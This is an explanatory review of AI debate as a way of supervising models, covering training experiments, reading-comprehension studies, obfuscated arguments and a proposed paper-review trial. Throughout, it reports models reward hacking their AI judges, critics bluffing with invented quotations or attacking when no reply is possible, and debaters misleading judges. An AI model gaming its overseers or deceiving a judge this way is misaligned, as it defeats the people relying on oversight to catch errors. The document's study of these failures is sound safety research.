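But the word limits may also prevent useful criticism, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers could see that the limits worked because they had an answer key. A developer working on tasks without one would have to use similar, checkable problems to choose a limit, and hope that it also worked on the actual tasks.

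Criticism is also less decisive here than in the theory of debate, where the judge can settle the dispute by checking one step. The reward depends only on the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step may still reach the right one. A judge who accepts the criticism may therefore still have to solve the problem to find out who should win.

A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what a critic can achieve. The researchers used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a frozen proposer. Critics rewarded for recognising correct solutions learned to do so fairly well, but those rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. This may partly explain why debate did not reach the performance of RLVR.

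### A rebuttal helps a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Debate with a critique then led to a more reliable judge and a more accurate proposer than RLAIF did, and adding a rebuttal improved both further.

Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In early tests, adding a rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge. The extra turn may therefore be useful only when the judge is too weak to keep up with the debaters.

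The arguments were unimpressive. Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed by making up quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's rebuttals were just as heated, but the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides.

### Attempts without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce reward hacking without a critic. In one version, the judge had to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem. The idea was that a correct solution would help expose a wrong one. But the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster than under RLAIF, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

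In another version, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than under RLAIF and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

Debate's result is more impressive because these other plausible changes made things worse, but they are only a small part of what a developer could try. Kenton and colleagues expect that, as models improve, debate will keep working better than two other remedies they did not test: updating the judge during training and limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point.

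### What the critic costs

Debate took more training steps than RLAIF to reach its best accuracy. About half of each batch went to the critic. Training two players was also less stable, so the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter.

In debate training, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each on half the problems, and learns from the solutions. On the other half, it writes one solution and several critiques, and learns from the critiques. If a critique, including the private reasoning, is as long as a solution, a debate step produces about 1.5 times as much text as an RLAIF step but only half as many solutions to learn from, or about three times as much text per solution. The lower learning rate probably increases the computation needed further, since each update achieves less.

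The two roles may also interfere with each other when one model plays both. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. Debate also makes the training software more complicated.

The published results do not compare debate and RLAIF at equal amounts of computation. With little computation, RLAIF would probably do better because it peaks sooner. With much more, debate would beat an RLAIF run that continued past its peak, since further training makes RLAIF worse. If an answer key or expert checks could show when to stop RLAIF, the choice would be between 72.6% from RLAIF and 74.7% from debate, which takes more computation.

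The developer could also use the extra computing for a better judge. Debate already uses a Flash-class model to examine every solution, while the RLAIF judge is a Flash Lite model working alone. A fairer comparison would be with RLAIF using a frozen Flash-class judge. In Wang's experiments, larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. For Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen pair, a judge as large as the debaters removed most of debate's advantage. Without this comparison, it isn't clear that debate is the best use of the extra computing.

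Debate's lower learning rate may also explain some of its stability. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show whether slower training would have delayed the hacking. But after debate's accuracy stopped rising, it stayed level for one and a half times as long as the rise had taken, which makes the learning rate less likely to be the whole explanation. An RLAIF run at debate's learning rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

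If the advantage is real, a developer who can spread the cost over many users may accept it, but one in a close race with competitors may be less willing to.

### A smaller experiment on easier problems

The other experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, as both proposer and critic. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems that is easier than DeepMind's set. The researchers tried two judges, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and the same Qwen model.

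The researchers trained the model in four ways: RLVR, consultancy (here essentially the same as RLAIF), debate with one critique, and debate in which the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then spoke again.

With the weak judge, both kinds of debate produced proposers that were more accurate than those from consultancy but less accurate than those from RLVR, the same order DeepMind found. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish. That judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could add little.

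However, the judge's verdicts got worse during debate training. In the longer debates with the weak judge, they worsened sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it often agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge became less reliable in the same way, but more slowly.

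Proposer accuracy still rose even though the judge rejected so many correct answers, because training compares each reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose half of the attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.06, so correct attempts average 0.04 above that and wrong ones 0.04 below. The judge's verdict is right only 54% of the time, yet training still pushes the proposer towards correct answers. Random variation in the verdicts makes such a small difference harder to learn from.

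Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

A bad judge can therefore still help train the proposer, provided it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the critic wins almost every debate, the judge rejects correct and wrong answers about equally often, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This could explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without word limits.

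The smaller experiment is weak evidence on its own, because its results come from a single random seed and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They described the results as signs of life. They estimated that a run of 100 steps with the longer debates cost about $250. At 512 debates per step, that is about half a cent per debate, compared with nearly $7 for ten minutes of a human judge's time.

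### Why the two teams saw different things

At DeepMind, training without a critic lowered accuracy, while debate kept the judge reliable. In the smaller experiment, accuracy rose even without a critic, and the judge got worse during debate.

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions. They believe this is why the other team limited each piece of text to 768 tokens, which made the model weaker at the start. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to fit solutions within that limit, which is less useful to a developer than learning new mathematics.

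The critic could also write much more, which gave it more ways to sway the judge. Its limit was 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words at about three quarters of a word per token, compared with at most 150 words at DeepMind. In the longer debates, it had two turns of that length.

Speaking last probably helped the critic, but it can't explain the whole difference, since DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment. The judges differed too. DeepMind's judge could reason at length before each of its eight verdicts, and it became much less reliable when the researchers removed that reasoning. Training length may also have mattered, because a short run can end before reward hacking lowers accuracy.

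The two teams' results therefore support the limited conclusion that, when the judge is weak, training with a critic can produce a more accurate proposer than training on the judge alone. Whether the judge remains reliable depends on the rules and on how well it resists a hostile critic.

A third attempt shows that results can depend heavily on the design of the debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models with only one billion parameters to answer questions about long texts. One player split a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. After training, the players exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play. Such small models may be too weak for a complicated game, and even before training they sometimes failed to give a valid probability. A protocol with good theoretical guarantees may therefore still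 be hard to learn, but this result is weak evidence about the simpler debates between stronger models.

### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic together with the proposer is essential, because in their early runs debate with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF and sometimes worse. They report no figures for these runs. If a frozen critic had worked as well, a developer could have saved money by training only the proposer, which by the rough count above would cut the text written for each solution by about a third.

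Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment suggests otherwise, since an untrained critic did about as well as one that chose its most damaging critiques.

Both findings may be right, because the proposer has far more chance to adapt to the critic during training than under best-of-N. The proposer could find a kind of mistake that a frozen critic always misses, then repeat it on thousands of problems. KataGo's attackers exploited a frozen opponent this way. Arcadia Alignment's researchers suggest that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

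Evidence from a related method also favours training. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names one likely error in a text or program, such as a false date or an input that makes the program fail. An outside check then tests whether the critic is right. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones.

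RLAC also needed fewer checks. A model trained this way to write eight-sentence biographies reached a factual accuracy score of 0.889 with 76,800 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 0.867 with 438,949. This is promising for training competitiveness, but RLAC's critic can't win by bluffing, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasively it argues. If the judge can be persuaded, training the critic may make it better at both finding errors and inventing them.

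The evidence therefore weakly favours training the critic in long runs. It is weak because DeepMind's frozen and trained critics differed in more than whether they were trained to criticise. A critic that shares the proposer's weights also gets better at mathematics whenever the proposer does, while a frozen critic does not.

An experiment could separate these effects by comparing three critics: a frozen model, an up-to-date copy of the proposer that gets no reward for criticising, and a fully trained critic. If the unrewarded copy did as well as the trained critic, a developer could train the proposer on the whole batch and would no longer reward a critic for misleading the judge.

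## Long texts and questions without an answer key

In the mathematics experiments, researchers withheld an existing answer key. Many jobs where debate could be most useful, such as answering questions about a large archive, have no answer key. Researchers have mostly studied an intermediate case, in which the judge answers questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed. The researchers know the right answers and can measure the judge's accuracy, but the judge has no quick way to find those answers.

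Nearly all of this work uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. Usually one debater defends the correct answer and the other defends the most tempting wrong one.

### Judges who could search the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They saw the whole story either alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

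The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. Across three groups of questions, accuracy ranged from 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotations, and 68% to 72% with quotations and arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

The writers had worked independently, so neither side could point out the other's mistakes. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw counter-arguments as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.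 Judges who can search the story mostly need to know where to look, and the quotations already show them.

### Judges who never saw the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. In consultancy, a single expert had twice the space and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

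The researchers scored judges by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ends at 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, while one who gives up immediately at 50% scores −1. The penalty for extra rounds stops judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

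Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter (2.7 rounds against 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so by this measure the average judge would have done better to guess immediately than to question a consultant.

Most of the wrong verdicts in consultancy came from dishonest consultants, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When judges got debates wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had not used the evidence well. Stronger debaters should make that mistake less often, but they may also be better at lying.

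Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 repeated quotations and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. They were more accurate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

A few months later, debates between newer models showed the same pattern as debates between people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model, playing the judge, rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and each transcript was limited to 900 words. The table gives judge accuracy in percent.

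| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | At least 89 (estimated) |
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard the models tried to persuade. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped them more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. The judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because training also pushes models to become more persuasive, but selecting among 16 drafts applies far less pressure than thousands of training updates.

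### What the hidden text contributes

Debate never beat a judge who simply read the story in these experiments. For the model judge, debate closed about 63% of the gap between having no help and having the text, while consultancy closed about 13%. Human judges came close to the estimate for readers, but that estimate is a lower bound. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling for their own questions at about 92.5%, and their judges reached 84%.

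A developer would therefore give the judge the text whenever possible. The science fiction stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, which a current model can read with little compute. Debate starts to make sense when the material is too long or too technical for the judge, and these stories were neither. The debates revealed only a small share of each story, which is some reason to expect the method to work on much longer texts, but the experiment didn't test that.

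Hiding the text also helps debate in ways that don't carry over to other tasks. A judge who starts with no evidence learns something from almost any genuine quotation, and an opponent can always quote what a liar left out. The software verifies each quotation, so part of every dispute rests on facts that neither side can fake. Debates about whether a proof works or a policy is wise have no equivalent check. The comparison also puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge therefore starts with even odds that the consultant is right, whereas a model trained in the usual way may be right much more often than that.

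In 2024, Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no text hidden from it. These included school mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. According to *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, debate did slightly better than consultancy, but it improved on the judge's unaided answers for only one of four judges. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. The post also describes a separate test on school mathematics, using 100 invented wrong answers and false proofs, with similar results.

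Much of debate's advantage on QuALITY therefore seems to come from giving the judge evidence it lacks. Debate can also help when the judge sees the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues later found substantial gains in that setting on code and grid puzzles, though their judges were newer and could check a criticism by working through it.

### Training the debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by self-play to win debates about long texts, rather than only selecting persuasive arguments. The judge answered more questions correctly when the debaters had this training. Training consultants to persuade the same kind of judge did not improve its accuracy.

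The contrast with consultancy depends on details of the experiment. An earlier report on the project, *NYU debate training update*, also described judges becoming more accurate as debaters improved, but the same happened in comparison cases without debate's distinctive features. The judge in those preliminary tests was a version of GPT-4-Turbo with extra training, because open models made too many errors and the standard GPT-4-Turbo gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Much of the result may therefore depend on having a judge trained for the task.

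Arnesen and colleagues' main result is also about judge accuracy. A developer would want to know whether debate training made the models better at answering questions about long texts, and how they compared with models trained by RLVR or RLAIF with the same amount of computation. The mathematics experiments measured proposer accuracy this way, but the reading experiments of 2022 to 2024 did not.

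### Judges who already have an opinion

Invented stories are convenient because judges know nothing about them in advance. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 91% of judges started within five points of 50–50. People asked about vaccines or energy policy usually start with an opinion, and a debater could win by agreeing with it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Debate made the judges more accurate overall, but consultancy did not.

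*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the largest experiment with human participants, which had 507 people across five conditions. It used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a specific claim, each writing three statements of at most 100 words.

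Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The debate group's rise is statistically significant, but the two groups started ten points apart, so part of the difference in how they changed may come from who happened to be in each. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, too few to be sure that the nine-point gap in final accuracy isn't due to chance.

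A judge who is right 58% of the time gives a weak training signal, though it can still be useful if the errors are mostly random. Among people who were at least 75% sure after the debate, 74% were right, so a developer could train on only those verdicts, but would still have to pay for the others. When several people's separate verdicts were combined by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting them discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy.

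The same debates did not consistently help language models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The better models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had little room to improve. The Gemma result is more worrying because automated training would use a model as the judge, and these debates reduced a weak judge's accuracy to about the level of guessing.

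All of these questions had right answers, but moral and other subjective questions may not. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes debates on such questions before a model judge. The study's design allowed the researchers to measure persuasion but not the judge's accuracy, and they found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. This could help honest debaters if those beliefs are sound, but it gives the model's biases an advantage if they aren't. Kenton and colleagues warn that their results in mathematics may not extend to value judgements or to tasks where the meaning of "correct" is unclear.

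Even reading-comprehension questions can be unclear. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the official answer as fully arguable in about 10% of cases. The judges guessed what the question's author had in mind, but a real user has no such author to consult. The right reading then depends on why the user is asking, which a debater would have to find out. The debater could also talk the judge into a reading that suits its case.

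Some researchers doubt that competitive debate suits such questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, point out that debate rewards models for persuading the judge, and propose that models work together to resolve their disagreements. This removes the incentive to mislead, but also the opponent's incentive to look for mistakes.

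### A flaw that nobody can find

In the reading experiments, the debaters could argue however they liked within a length limit. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this style of debate. Theorists have concentrated on obfuscated arguments, a problem Barnes described in 2020 that can make debate fail even with an attentive judge and a capable honest debater. A dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

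Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She argues that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Following the halving rule from the prime-counting game, she splits this range in two and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. But to win, he has to challenge the half that contains the divisor, and no published method can find the divisor of such a number in a practical amount of time. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,000 halvings, so if Bob guesses each time, his chance of reaching the divisor is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

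Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so cross-examining copies of her reveals nothing. The judge can't solve the problem with a general rule for debates where Bob fails to find a flaw. If the rule is that Alice wins, false claims like this one will succeed, and if the rule is that she loses, she will also lose when the number really is prime, because her argument looks exactly the same in that case.

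Bob could avoid the problem in this example by showing the judge the quick test. In a dispute about the causes of a recession, there may be no such test, only an argument with a hundred plausible steps. If each step is 99% likely to be sound, independently of the others, the chance that they all are is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument is then more likely to be wrong than right, even though a debater has no good reason to object to any particular step.

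This matters for competitiveness because obfuscation could be easier for a proposer trained under such rules than solving the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one requirement for a safety argument based on debate.

### Writing everything out, or estimating

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by dropping the repeated splitting. Alice has to write out her whole argument step by step, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater, who needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the judge, who needs much less.

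Under this rule, Alice couldn't use her argument about the 600-digit number, because she would have to write out a division for each of about 10³⁰⁰ candidates. But the rule also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out. It works only for questions that have a complete argument of manageable length, with steps that someone can check one by one. A calculation fits this description well. An answer that draws on 10,000 documents might fit if each document needs one simple judgement, but both debaters would have to work through all 10,000.

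*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduced prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a smaller claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

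Bob can now cast doubt on Alice's whole claim without knowing where the flaw is. If Alice divides the possible divisors into 100 ranges, he can give each range a 99% chance of containing none. Together, those figures imply that at least one range probably contains a divisor. Alice can beat him only by finding a range where his figure is clearly wrong, which requires finding the divisor herself.

But Bob could give the same figures if the number were prime. Each would be wrong by only one percentage point, too little for Alice to expose easily, but together they would discredit a true claim. The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely change the probability of the main one. It also assumes that the argument eventually reaches claims a person can check, and that Bob responds as well as possible to Alice's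 strategy.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras need stability only to ensure that true claims can win. Without it, an honest Bob can still defeat false claims, but a true claim may lose. That is safer than letting false claims win, but it is a serious problem for competitiveness, because training doesn't reward a model for correct answers that lose.

The newest reply makes Alice responsible for avoiding fragile arguments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent whose social-science paper relies on a statistical assumption. The judge will accept the assumption if most correct published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the true share is half or less, at least one sixth of all the papers must be among those she has misreported, so Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds and has at least a

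(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of catching her. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one misreported paper would change the result, and Bob might have to read all 50. Under the new rules he doesn't have to. He shows that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

This protocol gives honest players stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate does. Following the rules honestly is the best policy for both players on every question, whatever the opponent does. Prover–estimator debate protects against false claims only on average over many questions, and it may require Bob to adapt to Alice's particular strategy. Both protocols work for the same class of problems, though, so a true claim with only fragile support still can't win.

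The protocol can also need many debates. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of catching Alice at each level and the argument has five levels, his chance of reaching a false claim in a single run may be as low as 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Running about a thousand debates is still far less work than checking everything, which would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims if there are 99 smaller claims at each level. But the training signal is weak, since most runs would let a false claim pass. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only question.

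### Prover–estimator debate in practice

Guan and Hou tried to train very small models to use prover–estimator debate. Their questions came from QuALITY, and each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, an open model, and were then trained separately. The estimator could read the story. When a debate reached a simple claim, much stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) checked it several times and took a majority vote.

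The estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its stated probability and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimate of 90% for a true claim scores 0.01, and an estimate of 50% scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The prover earned reward for finding claims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its Brier score also fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model barely changed. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models were no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% at every level.

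Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not merely a matter of scale. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. The theory assumes players who respond well to each other, but real models learn from noisy rewards, and the problems compound. Incoherent claims are hard for the checkers to judge, so the estimator gets an unreliable training signal, and a badly calibrated estimator gives the prover little to learn from.

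Guan and Hou's evidence fits at least as well with the prover having had too little training to change much. They updated it only once every five iterations and ran at most 100 iterations in the main experiment, so it received no more than 20 updates, compared with 400 for SPIRAL's models. A prover whose behaviour barely changed has not learned to gain reward through dishonesty, although the paper's abstract describes players exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou say elsewhere in the paper that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well.

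The models' small size probably contributed too. The run with the 8-billion-parameter model is some evidence that size wasn't the only cause, but it took four days to complete 120 iterations and still had too few updates. Long texts don't seem to be an obstacle in themselves, since Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on them with a simpler protocol.

Guan and Hou also did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They kept the debates shallow to save computing, which left little room to hide a flaw. They report neither accuracy on new questions nor results for the two rival methods they had planned to test, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate. The result shows that this protocol is hard to train at small scale, but it provides very little evidence about whether the protocol would be competitive at a larger scale.

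Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting the prover learn against it. An easier check to run first would be to reward the same prover directly for correct answers, with the same 20 updates. If the prover still didn't improve, the cause would be the model or the amount of training, not the rules of the debate.

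## What a fair test beyond games and checkable problems would need

Debate is most useful to developers where no answer key exists, but that is also where it is hardest to test. A supervisor usually can't thoroughly check a long research plan or a long series of changes to a codebase. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rewarding a model for work that looks good is most likely to go wrong on these tasks.

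In most fields, later experiments expose errors that everyone missed at first. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that in AI safety research this correction may come too late, because a developer who trusts a wrong result could release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

### Substitutes for an answer key

The easiest substitute is a set of questions whose answers the researchers know but never use as a reward. Most of the experiments on code, mathematics and long texts worked this way. But answer keys can contain errors. A later review of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions, sorted its questions into verified, revised and uncertain ones. *Theoria* (2026) reports that even on the cleanest part of that set, some answers that differed from the key were defensible. A more basic weakness is that questions with short, definite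 answers may be unusually easy to settle by debate.

Experts can also grade the work afterwards. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that in a "sandwiching" experiment, a non-expert supervises a model on a task the non-expert couldn't do or judge alone. An expert who took no part then grades the result. The closer the result comes to what expert supervision would have achieved, the better the method. But experts may not check everything. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), three researchers graded AI-written literature surveys for organisation, writing, completeness and use of sources, but nobody asked them to verify every technical claim. A debate-trained model that had learned to sound authoritative could do well with such graders.

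Researchers can check predictions by waiting for the outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model to forecast real events and rewarded it once the results were known. Its Brier score improved by 27%. Researchers can also test predictions with experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, asked five models to predict the effects, and compared the predictions with the results. The best model correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes.

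But outcomes are a noisy measure of reasoning. Many of the changes Bansal and colleagues tested had effects so small that whether they helped may have depended on how the data happened to be divided. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also notes that online search can leak the answers to old forecasting questions. If outcomes arrive soon enough to serve as rewards in training, the developer can use RLVR, as Turtel and colleagues did, and may not need debate.

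Finally, researchers can plant errors in documents and see whether a model finds them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the study had reported all its measures. Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes scientists make, and Litvak did not measure how often the reviewers reported errors that weren't there.

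Planted errors are probably the best basis for a first trial. Researchers can make as many as they need, adjust the difficulty, and use documents long enough to resemble real work. They can then use the other substitutes to test whether the results hold for natural errors.

### A trial on reviewing research papers

Suppose a model reads a research paper and must either identify an error that would overturn the paper's main conclusion or state that there is none. Half of the papers contain one such error, planted for the test, and the other half are unaltered. The model is correct if it identifies the planted error or states that an unaltered paper has none. A model that always answered "none" would score 50%.

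Even unaltered papers may contain serious errors. If a review reports one, experts should check it, and if they agree, the researchers should correct the answer key for every method in the trial. The papers should be newer than the models' training data so that no model remembers the original. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used papers posted after the models' training data ended and measured false alarms on unaltered copies.

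The trial needs four groups of training runs. In each group, the proposer writes the review and the judge reads the whole paper, because hiding the paper from the judge would make debate look more useful than it is.

| Arm | What the judge reads besides the paper |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | The review |
| Consultancy | The review and a long defence of it by the proposer |
| Debate | The review and a critique |
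| Debate with a rebuttal | The review, a critique and the proposer's reply |

The consultant's defence should be as long as the critique and rebuttal together, so that the judge reads the same amount in both conditions. Every run should start from the same model and use the same frozen judge, which should be weaker than the proposer. The training papers can contain planted errors too, but the key to those errors must not affect the reward in these runs. A separate RLVR run could use the key to estimate how much the model could learn from these papers.

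Jiang and colleagues' cooperative method, in which two models try to resolve their disagreement, would be a sensible fifth arm if the budget allows. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time after a standard debate, but the models had not been trained for either.

Every arm of the test should get the same total computation, including what critics and judges use to generate text. If a step of debate training uses 1.5 times as much computation as a step of RLAIF, RLAIF should get 1,500 steps for every 1,000 steps of debate. Each arm should also get the same amount of tuning for its prompts and settings, because a well-tuned debate would beat a poorly tuned baseline. An extra RLAIF run should use the same total computation with a larger judge.

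Before training begins, the researchers must decide when it will stop. Kenton and colleagues compared the methods at each run's peak, which a developer without an answer key couldn't find. It would be fairer to compare the models that exist when the budget runs out. To show that nobody had changed the plan, Wang locked each stage's specification with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file.

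Graders should not know which arm produced a review. Since debate might teach a recognisable style, someone outside the trial should first reduce each review to the location of the alleged error and a short explanation. A pilot should also test how hard the errors are to find. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. Today's models are stronger than the ones in that study, so the errors would have to be harder still to keep accuracy near 75%.

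### How many papers and how many runs

The number of papers depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The usual standards are 5% significance and 80% power. If two methods are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If they really differ by the chosen amount, it will detect this 80% of the time. For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of papers per arm is about

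*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% standards. With 74% for one method and 76% for the other, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3748 / 0.0004, or roughly 7,350.

| Accuracies | Difference | Papers per arm | If the arms share papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% and 76% | 2 points | 7,350 | 3,700 |
| 72.5% and 77.5% | 5 points | 1,170 | 590 |
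| 70% and 80% | 10 points | 290 | 150 |

The last column assumes that all the arms review the same papers, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Researchers can then compare the arms on each paper, so differences in difficulty between papers matter less. The column also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the arms' scores, which would halve the number needed. Researchers would have to estimate the real correlation from the pilot.

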